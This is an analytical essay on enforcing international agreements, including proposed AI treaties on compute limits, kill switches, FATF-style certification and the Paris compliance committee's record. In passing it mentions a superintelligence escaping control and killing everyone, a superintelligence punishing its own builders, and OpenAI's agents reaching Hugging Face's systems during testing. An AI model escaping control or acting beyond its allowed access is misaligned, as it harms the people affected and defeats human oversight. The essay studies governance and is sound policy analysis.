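Downs and colleagues concede two points that limit their argument. They think changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined, and they focus on enforcement partly because policymakers have a better idea of how to change it. They also observe that politicians often keep penalties low on purpose because they expect to want to break the rules themselves, for instance to protect an industry in a recession. So even if deep treaties need strong penalties, governments would have to agree to penalties that they might face themselves.

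### When one breach ends the game

This reasoning assumes that a state that cheats can still be punished later. That may be false for artificial superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If the first state to build it gained a permanent military and economic lead, the others might never be able to respond.

To show the effect in the model, suppose that cheating has a probability p of producing a permanent lead, which gives the cheat 5 in every later period. Otherwise cooperation collapses, and the cheat gets 1 as before. Compliance now requires w × (1 − p) to be at least 0.5. If the cheat has a one-in-four chance of success, w must rise from 0.5 to 0.67. If the chance is even or better, no value of w below 1 is enough. Patience is no longer enough to sustain the treaty, because a patient government also highly values a permanent lead. A harsher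 penalty would help if there were still some chance of imposing it, but no penalty could deter a breach that was certain to succeed.

The situation is different if nobody could win. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods could escape control and kill everyone, including its builders. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies this danger. A government that fully shared their view would not need a threat to stop it from cheating. The threat is meant for governments that consider the danger exaggerated or think they could manage it, because they would still find the payoffs from cheating tempting.

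Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes an unusual way to restore punishment after a successful breach. He wants a widely endorsed public agreement that anyone who breaks an AI treaty should lose more than they gained, with the future superintelligence imposing the penalty. If it shared human ideas about treachery and learned of the agreement, perhaps from its training data, it could refuse to reward the people who built it by cheating, or punish them. Anyone planning a breach would have to worry about this.

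The obvious objection is that the builders might make a system that obeys only them. Manheim replies that such a system would not be trustworthy and would end in disaster for its creators. That may be true, but the threat would deter the builders only if they believed it, and people willing to race for superintelligence are probably confident they can control it. Manheim claims only that the agreement might shift incentives somewhat, and he says it would not be enough to ensure safety. The alternative is to stop a breach before it succeeds.

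### The MIRI draft agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 tries to do this by stopping AI development well short of superintelligence, potentially for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. That limit is slightly below the scale of some leading models of 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, which would let developers get more capable models from the same amount of computation.

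This is a very deep commitment by Downs and colleagues' definition, because companies would have to give up work they were already doing and planned to expand. On the enforcement view, only strong penalties could sustain such an agreement, and the draft provides them.

Within 120 days, each party would have to move its large groups of AI chips into declared sites open to inspection. This would cover any group with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If one party accused another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The case could then go to an Executive Council. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, but Scher and colleagues hope the process would be quick enough for parties to wait for a ruling before acting alone.

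After finding a breach, the Council could impose extra monitoring, order the party to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A party could take these actions without the Council's permission if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the rules. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try milder measures such as trade restrictions. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat had ended. The Council would review the action afterwards.

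A penalty does little to deter cheating if a party can leave the agreement first. The draft therefore requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. The state would remain subject to protective actions after leaving.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a similar limit on computation but recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal. He worries that a country outside the agreement could catch up while members wait to leave, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. His rule would make joining less risky but give the other members less time to respond if a major power left in order to race.

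### Who would punish the United States or China?

The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus. It could discipline almost any other country, but the draft does not require an accused member to step aside, so the two countries whose breaches would matter most could each veto a finding against themselves.

An alternative draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this problem. It accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and proposes a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, but most decisions, including the approval of inspections, would need only a majority. The council could therefore rule against a great power. This would probably also make the great powers less willing to join, since the United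 States and China would have a weaker position than in the Security Council, where both have a veto.

Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council by arguing that it reflects who leads in AI and lets the agreement change quickly. They expect each power to watch the other with its own intelligence agencies, and the agreement's technical body would give both governments all the information it collected. In practice, then, the United States and China would each have to punish the other for violations.

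Other countries could help punish a violator, but each would be tempted to leave that to others. Downs notes that members have less incentive to punish a violator as a treaty's membership grows, particularly when they cannot exclude it from the benefits they produce. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and the Netherlands is home to the main supplier of the machines needed to produce them, so both could put unusual pressure on a violator by refusing to sell to it. However, Taiwan depends on American support for its security, so it seems unlikely to lead a campaign against Washington.

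Force raises a more serious problem. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges and the 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. A government that struck a data centre in China or the United States would risk nuclear war to prevent a disaster that might not happen. The threat of a strike would not deter an accused government that thought its rival would back down.

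The threat would be even less believable for a small breach. Nobody is likely to bomb a country over a training run 20% above the limit. A government could exceed the limit a little at a time, and the others might never consider any single step worth a war. The draft's milder penalties suit such cases better, but the United States and China could veto any that the Council tried to impose.

A party could also attack by mistake, acting on evidence that it alone had judged credible, and the Council would review the evidence only after the attack. The draft says that other parties will not treat a proper protective action as provocative, but this is unlikely to reassure a government under attack. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training an AI model is not an armed attack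 in any ordinary sense.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is safer to write down the conditions and limits. Their draft makes force a last resort and forbids using a protective action to annex territory or change a regime. They also think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences in advance. Both points are reasonable, and a written rule could prevent some misunderstandings, but it could also give an aggressive government a respectable excuse.

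Their main reply is that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use limited force. They accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they suggest starting with smaller steps, such as confidence-building measures and greater transparency about AI projects. The threat of force would be more credible if leaders became that worried, but leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill them would also have much less reason to cheat. The threats matter most when one government is not convinced, and that government would be the most likely to see a strike as aggression and retaliate.

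### Keys to each other's hardware

A less violent way to punish a great power would be to switch off its AI chips. Finke describes proposals in which the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any party could stop another's development by withholding its key. Scher and colleagues mention two versions. In one, American and Chinese officials would install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, and either government could shut the other's down permanently. In the other, new chips would keep running only while several countries continued to approve their licences. Scher and colleagues left both out of their draft to keep its deterrents to a minimum.

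In terms of the model, keys could almost eliminate the delay between detection and punishment. They would also make punishment much less burdensome for the party that imposes it, so the threat would be easier to believe. With the licensing version, a party could also renew the licences if an accusation turned out to be wrong.

It is hard to build a lock that both sides trust. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine a proposed security processor that would sit alongside an AI chip and control what it may do. If one bloc designed the processors for the other's chips, it could plant flaws in the licensing system and use them to restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They suggest passing everything through two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Nested protective casings, each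 made by a different bloc, could guard the mechanism against tampering. They expect that an international body would eventually have to set the standard and oversee production. Chips made before the system existed would need separate controls.

Even if a lock on AI chips worked perfectly, governments would still have to decide when to use it. A country could switch off its rival's chips during a trade dispute or just before a war, harming hospitals and banks that relied on those chips as well as any forbidden project. If each side could disable the other's chips, each might hold back for fear of losing its own. A country would be less restrained if it depended less on AI or thought the other was about to act first.

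Finke hopes for such infrastructure but plans for an agreement without it. Under such an agreement, he expects the great powers to face only minor material consequences for a breach and to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

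## The case for combining help with penalties

Chayes and Chayes accept coercion in egregious cases, and Downs accepts that some agreements need no penalties. The mixed view combines these concessions in one procedure, in which a committee begins with help and moves on to penalties if the party does not respond. The committee should rarely reach the penalties, but the prospect of them gives a party a reason to take the help seriously.

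### Help first, then escalation

The general argument comes from the regulation of companies. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite considered when an inspector should persuade a company and when to punish it. Companies that break rules for profit will take advantage of an inspector who only persuades. An inspector who always punishes will antagonise companies that meant to comply, which may then hide information and contest every finding. Inspectors usually can't tell in advance which kind of company they are dealing with.

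Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommended a pyramid of responses. Regulators start at the base with persuasion, where most cases should end. If persuasion fails, they escalate to warnings, fines, criminal charges, suspension of the company's licence and finally its permanent removal. They return to milder measures if the company starts to cooperate.

Offering help before imposing penalties can make the penalties more likely to fall on parties that are cheating. Suppose 100 parties are in breach of a treaty, 90 because they lack capacity and 10 because they are cheating, and the committee doesn't know which are which. If it punishes everyone, 90 of the 100 penalties fall on parties that lack capacity. If it offers help first, and this brings four-fifths of the 90 into compliance but none of the cheats, 28 parties remain in breach. Penalizing them would still punish 18 parties that need more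 help, but the share of penalties falling on cheats would rise from 10% to 36%.

Offering help first delays penalties. A cheating state can accept advisers, agree to a plan and keep cheating while the committee waits for progress reports. In the enforcement view's model, a slower response also makes cheating more tempting. Escalating from help to penalties therefore suits breaches that do limited damage while the committee investigates.

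The pyramid also needs its middle steps. A regulator whose only penalty is closing a business will seldom use it, and the business knows that. If the regulator does use it, the result may be disproportionate, as happened in the United States in June 2026. The Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging risks and the lack of proportionate remedies. A treaty that offered nothing between a reminder and a military strike would also lack proportionate remedies.

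### How the European Union deals with its members

The most detailed evidence that this approach works on governments comes from the European Union. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002) describes the EU's compliance system as a "management-enforcement ladder". Before anyone has broken a rule, the European Commission, the EU's executive, pays for regions to adjust, gives new members extra time and publishes guidance where the law is unclear. Between 1993 and 1999 it also financed exchanges of the national officials who apply single-market rules.

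If the Commission suspects a breach, often because a citizen or company has complained, it first talks to the government informally. If that fails, it sends a formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion" that sets out its legal case, and finally takes the government to the European Court of Justice. The Commission wins about 90% of the judgments. It also publicises breaches in press releases and scoreboards. Since 1993, if a government ignores a judgment, the Commission has been able to bring a second case and ask the Court for a daily fine.

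Tallberg gives the stage at which the Commission closed each of 1,900 cases in 1999.

| Stage at which the case closed | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| During informal contact | 763 | 40.2% |
| After the formal notice | 593 | 31.2% |
| After the reasoned opinion | 435 | 22.9% |
| After referral to the Court, before judgment | 40 | 2.1% |
| After judgment, before a second round | 46 | 2.4% |
| During the second round | 23 | 1.2% |

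About 94% of the cases never reached the Court. Between 1997 and 2000 the Commission proposed fines of €6,000 to €264,000 a day in 21 cases. The Court had to impose only one, on Greece for dumping waste in Crete.

Tallberg concludes that help and coercion reinforce each other, but his figures for 1978 to 2000 make it doubtful that fines account for much of the compliance. Of the 15,577 formal notices the Commission sent in those years, only 38% led to a reasoned opinion and 11% to the Court, and for most of that period no fines existed. Governments may have settled to avoid a humiliating judgment, or because they had misunderstood the rule. A closed case also shows only that the Commission was satisfied, and Tallberg notes that it is hard to measure whether governments apply EU rules in practice. So the record supports escalating steps with a court near the top, but it provides less evidence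 about whether fines are needed as well.

Fines have since faced a harder test, against governments that broke the rules deliberately. In 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an order about the disciplining of judges. In 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, over its treatment of asylum seekers. Neither government complied quickly, and the Commission collected the fines by deducting them from EU funds due to each country. An AI committee would probably be unable to collect fines from the United States or China this way, because it is unlikely to hold money owed to them.

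It would also lack the EU's independent institutions. EU members can bring cases against each other, but they almost never do, because litigation is expensive and awkward and the other side may retaliate. They leave enforcement to the Commission instead. Citizens and companies can also sue a government in its own courts and claim compensation for losses its breach caused. Tallberg thinks these features make the EU more effective than treaties whose members run the procedure themselves. He also finds some support for the mixed view in trade, environmental and human rights treaties, but nothing as strong as the EU.

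### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a closer model for AI because it puts pressure on governments without a court or even a treaty. The leaders of the G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It sets standards for laws against money laundering and, since 2001, terrorist financing. According to Trager, its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

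The FATF has experts from other countries read a government's laws, meet its officials and grade both the laws and how well they work. The experts do not inspect banks. A country with serious failings usually has a year to correct them. If it does not, the FATF may put it on what is commonly called the grey list, and the government agrees to a plan with deadlines. The FATF removes the country once a visit confirms that it has carried out the plan. Countries that pose the greatest risk, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a blacklist, and the FATF calls on its members to apply extra checks to transactions with them.

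Banks impose most of the cost. As Trager explains, a bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars. Many banks therefore stop dealing with blacklisted countries, and business with grey-listed ones becomes more expensive. This makes the grey list hard to classify. Formally, it combines naming with an agreed plan, and the FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every grey-listed country. But FATF members know how investors will react, so in practice grey-listing is close to a sanction.

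Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This large estimate deserves some caution, because countries on the list often have political or economic troubles that would put off investors anyway. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used records of international bank payments and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change.

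Listing also seems to prompt countries to pass laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries criminalized the financing of terrorism sooner than others did. The threat of listing can prompt reforms too. South Africa's parliament passed a package of them in December 2022 in the hope of staying off the grey list. The FATF still listed the country two months later, and removed it in October 2025 after it had completed its plan.

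In a 2022 review, the FATF reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still did too little to enforce them. Some of the apparent success may therefore come from governments passing whatever laws would get them off the list.

Critics often complain that the lists mostly affect weak states. Most listed countries are poor or small, and they often struggle to staff a financial regulator. When banks withdraw, migrants and charities can also find it harder to send money. Richer countries such as Iceland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have also spent time on the grey list, but the FATF accepted part of the criticism. In 2024 it decided to concentrate on countries with larger financial sectors and to give the poorest countries two years instead of one to correct their failings. In effect, it moved towards the managerial view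 for countries that lack capacity and kept the threat of listing for the rest.

### An AI body modelled on the FATF

Shlomit Wagman, who worked on the FATF's standards, argues in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Governments built nuclear weapons at facilities that others could identify, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. Banks, like AI companies, compete fiercely and face risks that no single company can contain. The comparison with finance fits the use of AI models better than their creation, because training the largest models requires enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a suspicious bank transfer.

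Trager proposes that governments create a standards body for AI the way they created the FATF, through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. He thinks this could take months. The standards could prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept monitoring and safety tests by third parties. They could also allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision, and only if people can stop the process.

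Each government would write these standards into its own law, and the body would certify the countries that had done so and name those that had not. It would check compliance without sending foreign inspectors into companies. For example, it could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. It could also collect data from the firms that supply computing power to developers, and some leading developers might agree to share information directly.

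Members would trade AI technology only with countries that meet the standards. They could refuse AI products and services whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and stop selling those countries advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. Trager suggests that the Netherlands could withhold its chipmaking machines, Germany its optical equipment and South Korea its memory chips.

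Each member would still prefer others to bear the cost of a trade ban. In an earlier version of the scheme, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own access to the market. States would have to cooperate to avoid punishing a violator, whereas most treaties require them to cooperate to punish one. This should work well if most large markets belong, and badly at the start, when losing the certificate would mean losing little trade.

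The 2023 proposal covers only civilian AI. It leaves out systems that governments build for purposes such as defence and intelligence, on the grounds that military arms control will take longer. This exclusion makes the proposal easier for governments to accept, but a government could keep its certificate while running a dangerous project of its own.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to use access to their markets to press AI companies on safety, without waiting for the United States or China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their October article for Project Syndicate. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, along with the EU's members, would jointly require AI companies to pass safety tests before release and accept independent audits. A company that refused would lose access to all their markets. The countries would also share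 testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents, so the plan would help governments as well as put pressure on companies.

Market access gives middle powers less influence over a company when it isn't trying to sell anything. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that the main incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before the systems had customers. In one of them, OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Middle powers could make safe testing a condition of later sales. That might influence a company that plans to sell the model, but it would not affect one that keeps its best model for its own use.

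### Helping governments and fining companies

The two-level design directs help at states and penalties at AI developers. A treaty would require each state to regulate its developers, and a facilitative committee would help states do so. Each state's domestic law would punish developers that break its rules.

The EU already has domestic penalties. Its AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Act also allows the gradual escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The Commission can open a structured dialogue with a company before it demands information or changes to a model, and it can ultimately order the company to withdraw the model from the market.

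The United States has no federal equivalent. Biometric Update contrasts binding duties under EU and Californian law with a voluntary federal process. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed compulsory outside testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Under his proposal, the government could block a release and impose fines based on revenue.

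One advantage of this division is that a government may accept a committee that cannot punish it, while a domestic regulator could still penalize companies. The regulator can also reward a company for an honest report by waiving a fine, as the American aviation authority does for pilots. And because domestic officials would handle the companies' secrets, governments would have less reason to fear that technology would leak to rivals, a concern that Trager and colleagues regard as a major obstacle to international inspection.

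However, the penalties work only if the government is willing to use them. Japan's nuclear regulator had legal powers over power companies before Fukushima, but it was too close to the industry to use them properly. A government that sees its AI companies as the key to beating a rival could also fail to use its powers, and a facilitative committee could do little except ask why. The Trump administration argues that regulation holds back innovation the country needs in its race with China, according to the Perfil column *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. Yet its order to Anthropic in June shows that it can stop a company within hours, so the committee could not attribute inaction to a lack of capacity.

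Other countries' regulators can fill part of the gap. The EU can fine an American company that sells in Europe whether or not the US government approves. It has no such power over a state laboratory, and there may be no company to fine if the government builds the system.

### Candour under threat of a penalty

A committee that can eventually punish may learn less in the early stages, because parties may be less willing to report their own breaches. The EU and the FATF are weak tests of this worry, since neither relies much on such reports. Complaints reveal most suspected breaches of EU law, and the FATF's experts can read a country's laws. But much of what matters in AI happens inside a few companies, and outsiders may never hear that a model behaved dangerously in a private test.

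Trager's design reduces the disincentive to report incidents by tying the penalty to a country's laws. A government could report a terrible incident and keep its certificate, as long as it had the required laws. But the FATF's experience suggests that a standards body also has to judge whether the laws work. Once the AI body did this, every incident report would become evidence against the country that sent it.

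One solution would be to have a separate organisation collect the incidents and remove the names, as NASA does for American pilots. The certifying body would then lose some of the evidence it needs, and with so few frontier developers, readers might still guess which one was involved. Another solution would be to penalise only concealment, so that a country would face no consequences for an incident it reported but could lose its certificate if data from cloud providers or a whistleblower revealed one it had hidden. This would give governments a reason to report incidents, as long as they thought the body had a fair chance of finding out about them anyway.

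### The countries that control the chips

It is less clear that a list could discipline the United States or China, and the FATF's record is discouraging. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest grade for keeping track of who really owns companies, but the FATF never put it on the grey list. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, yet did not blacklist it in the following two years despite Ukrainian requests. Banks fear the lists largely because they fear American regulators and need access to dollars, so the lists would be hard to use against the United States.

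The countries that supply the chip industry have some leverage over both powers, but several are American allies under pressure from Washington. The Bengali version of the Perfil column, published in Prothom Alo, cites a Reuters report that the State Department was preparing to press its partners to choose sides in the AI competition. These governments seem unlikely to cut off the United States if a standards body failed to certify it.

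Enforcement would also be less automatic than in finance. Thousands of banks decide for themselves whether dealing with a listed country is worth the risk, so no government has to take responsibility for cutting it off. But only a handful of companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and their governments already control many of the exports. Refusing to supply a great power would therefore be an open political decision, and the great power would know whom to blame. A rule requiring members to enforce the ban would give a small government some protection from that blame, but perhaps not enough.

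China would be difficult for a different reason. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to cut off that access would put less pressure on it. Certification might appeal to China if it restored that trade, but the United States would have to agree to sell the chips. China is also building an alternative, the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which according to Perfil has 38 member countries and promises to help developing countries use AI. Those members could offer China markets and partners outside Trager's system.

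Beijing may still accept some combinations of help and pressure. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report written mainly by Chinese institutions, praises the International Atomic Energy Agency for combining rigorous inspections with technical assistance, and suggests that AI governance could draw on its example. The report also criticises export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset. Chinese experts may therefore find inspections easier to accept than trade limits, which is roughly the opposite of what Trager proposes.

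Trager expects both the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. For the United States, this depends on whether those partners would give up American AI. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June, foreign customers had no say, which suggests that they depend on American decisions at least as much as American companies depend on them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* describes a deeper obstacle to any coordinated slowdown, which is that states increasingly associate AI with survival and military advantage, and neither Washington nor Beijing trusts the other enough to hold back. A government that thinks this way would readily accept losing some export revenue.

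A certification system could still be useful against less powerful countries. If the United States and China adopted strict rules for their own reasons, a developer might move its training to a country with cheap electricity and lax oversight. That country would need imported chips and foreign customers, so the threat of listing could make it regulate the developer. If it wanted to regulate but didn't know how, the 2023 proposal would let the international body monitor companies on its behalf.

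## Do states fail because they cannot comply or because they do not want to? The Paris committee's record

If the managerial view is right, parties in breach should respond to a committee that can only ask questions and offer help, but if the enforcement view is right, those that gain from a breach should ignore the committee or do just enough to avoid further questions. The Paris Agreement is the clearest test because almost every state belongs to it and most of them missed the same deadline in February 2025.

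### What the committee may examine

Article 15 of the Agreement created the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC) and requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Governments chose this design partly because of their experience with penalties under the Kyoto Protocol, whose compliance committee finished its work in 2025, according to UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025). The PAICC's twelve members serve as individual experts. Two come from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the least developed countries and one from the small island states.

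A party may bring its own difficulties to the committee. The committee may also open a case without anyone's permission, but only if a party has failed to do one of four things:

- submit a national climate plan and keep one in force
- send in its mandatory reports on emissions, progress and, for developed countries, the support they give to others
- take part in a session where other parties ask about its progress
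- if it is a developed country, send a forecast every two years of the climate finance it will provide

In these cases the committee can check whether a document exists, but not how good it is. It may consider the content of a party's reports only if the party consents and the reports show "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules. By July 2026 the committee had 43 expert reviews of such reports, but PAICC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) records that members were still discussing how to decide what was significant or persistent. Most parties have filed only one report, which makes it hard to call an inconsistency persistent, and the next round is not due until 31 December 2026.

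The committee cannot act on the ambition of a party's climate target or on the party's failure to meet it. The Agreement obliges each party to prepare a plan and pursue policies aimed at achieving it, but not to succeed. If a government promises a 5% cut in emissions and delivers none, the committee has no grounds to open a case as long as the government submits the required documents.

Once it has a case, the committee can discuss the party's difficulties, connect the party with bodies that provide money or training, and recommend an action plan. In cases it may open on its own, it can also issue findings of fact. Publicly identifying a party is therefore about the harshest thing the committee can do.

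### From 171 missing plans to 45

New plans, with targets for 2035, were due on 10 February 2025. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a London research institute, counted 13 on time in *Only 13 countries submitted 2035 climate targets on time* (2025). News reports gave 10 or 15, and the committee's own figures imply 18. On any of these counts, more than nine in ten parties were late, including most of the large emitters. The website Carbon Brief estimated that the latecomers produced 83% of global emissions, according to IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline*.

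Four days before the deadline, Simon Stiell, the head of the treaty's secretariat, had said that "taking a bit more time" to produce first-rate plans made sense, and that countries should file by September at the latest. Filing late was still a breach, but he had more or less excused it in advance.

The committee met in the first week of April. It opened cases against the 171 parties that had filed no plan and against 37 parties over missing reports. It took no action against six parties that had filed their plans late but before the meeting ended. According to PAICC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), the committee gave parties until 22 September to explain themselves and reminded those that replied that it had no power to change the original deadline. Over the next fifteen months, the number of missing plans fell by almost three-quarters.

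| Committee meeting | New plans since the last meeting | Parties still without a new plan | Parties that had not replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 171 | – |
| July 2025 | 8 | 163 | – |
| September–October 2025 | 33 | 130 | Over 45 |
| March 2026 | 75 | 55 | 28 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 45 | 12 |

By 10 July 2026, 149 of the 194 parties had submitted a new plan. The other 45 still had an older one in force.

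*Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026), by the American think tank Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), gives a different total. It also reports that the committee approached 171 parties and that 45 still had no plan, but it counts 106 plans submitted in between. The difference between 171 and 45 is 126, which is also the sum of the four batches in the table, so 106 is probably a mistake. C2ES also writes that 208 parties had failed to meet their obligations, but the treaty had only 195 parties. UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) shows that 208 is the number of cases, 171 over plans and 37 over reports, so at least 13 parties had one of each.

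### Naming the silent

In March 2026, 28 governments had still sent the committee no information despite several reminders. The committee decided to write to each of them individually, and its members discussed naming any that had neither filed nor replied by the July meeting. PAICC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) notes "divergent views" and a decision to wait. In July, 12 parties were still silent, and the members disagreed again about naming them. They invited the 12 to a consultation in September and put off the decision until then.

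The committee's published reports do not give the arguments on either side, but it is easy to see why the members were divided. Publicity is easy to use and is the only pressure the committee can apply. But it comes close to punishment, which Article 15 rules out, and a government that does not answer letters may be unable to because it is at war. The committee tries to decide by consensus, and if that fails it needs three-quarters of the members present and voting, so four objectors out of twelve could have blocked the idea.

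In September the members agreed to go ahead. The committee's annual report in October named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, which relays an article by Climate Home News. The names appeared in a note explaining that the committee wanted to encourage the three governments to engage. The report also acknowledged that national capacities and circumstances might explain delays. The committee invited all three to a meeting in early 2027.

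The number of silent parties had therefore fallen from 12 to 3 in about three months. The threat of publicity may have caused this, but the committee had offered the 12 a consultation at the same time. The number had also already fallen from over 45 to 28 before the members' discussion of naming became public, so friendly reminders had clearly persuaded some governments to reply. The last few may have needed the threat, or just a letter addressed to them individually.

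A state can also answer the committee without submitting a plan. UA.News reports that around 30 states still had no new plan in October, including Egypt, Vietnam and Argentina. *45 länder saknar fortfarande nya klimatplaner* (2026), an article in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling, lists these three among the world's 40 largest emitters. The committee did not name them, because it named only parties that had failed to answer. A government could therefore stay off the list indefinitely by writing back to describe its difficulties.

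### The reasons governments gave

By autumn 2025 the committee had received replies on behalf of dozens of parties. PAICC's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2025) summarizes their reasons, and the table sorts the main ones by whether they suggest that a government could not file or did not want to.

| Reason given | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Too little money, or money that came late | Incapacity |
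| No working emissions inventory, poor data, too few modelling experts | Incapacity |
| Difficulty hiring staff or contractors | Incapacity |
| Armed conflict | Incapacity |
| Ministries that did not coordinate | Either |
| Long national reviews and approvals | Either |
| A change of government | Either |

None of the listed reasons clearly points to unwillingness. This supports the managerial view only if the parties told the truth, and a government that had decided not to try is unlikely to have said so in writing. A long approval process may mean that there are too few officials to do the work, or that the finance minister opposes the target. The committee also published the reasons without naming the parties that gave them, so outsiders cannot check a reason against that country's circumstances.

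Some of the incapacity is certainly real. Miljö & Utveckling reports that civil war stopped Sudan's work on its plan. A fine would not have produced the plan.

Lack of capacity is a much worse explanation for lateness among the largest economies. International Business Times' *Almost All Nations Miss UN Deadline For New Climate Targets* lists the United States, Britain and Brazil as the only G20 members to file on time. The European Union has as much climate expertise as any government in the world, so it was able to write a plan, and it intended to file one. It still had no formal plan in late October 2025 because France, Germany and Hungary had not agreed on the target, according to Hindustan Times' *UN assessment finds nations delaying crucial climate action*. Chayes and Chayes would attribute this delay to the time that compliance takes. An advocate of enforcement could reply that the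 members might have agreed sooner if lateness had carried a penalty.

India was waiting for its cabinet's approval at the same point. Its environment minister had promised a plan by December, but India filed it only after the committee's March meeting. An Indian official told Climate Home News (2026) that the plan would reflect the country's disappointment with the global climate finance goal agreed in 2024. India has long argued that developing countries cannot promise more without more money. That argument is partly a bargaining position and partly a claim about capacity, but the claim is about paying for emissions cuts, and India clearly had enough officials to write a plan.

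Argentina comes closest to plain unwillingness. Its government, which has considered leaving the Agreement, announced emissions caps for 2030 and 2035 at an online event in November 2025. It had therefore done the difficult part, but nearly a year later it still had not put the numbers into a plan and sent it to the UN. Technical help would not address whatever was holding it back.

Unclear rules, the other main cause of breaches on the managerial view, mattered less here. Committee members disagreed about whether each new plan has to run to a later date than the last. They also could not agree on which countries count as developed and therefore must submit forecasts of climate finance. Neither gap in the rules would lead a government to file no plan at all. The filing deadline was clear enough, although some members wanted a more effective way to tell governments about the next one, 11 February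 2030.

The replies therefore support the managerial view for many poor countries, where money, data and trained staff were scarce. Most of the large late filers could have filed earlier but put it off. Very few seem to have refused outright.

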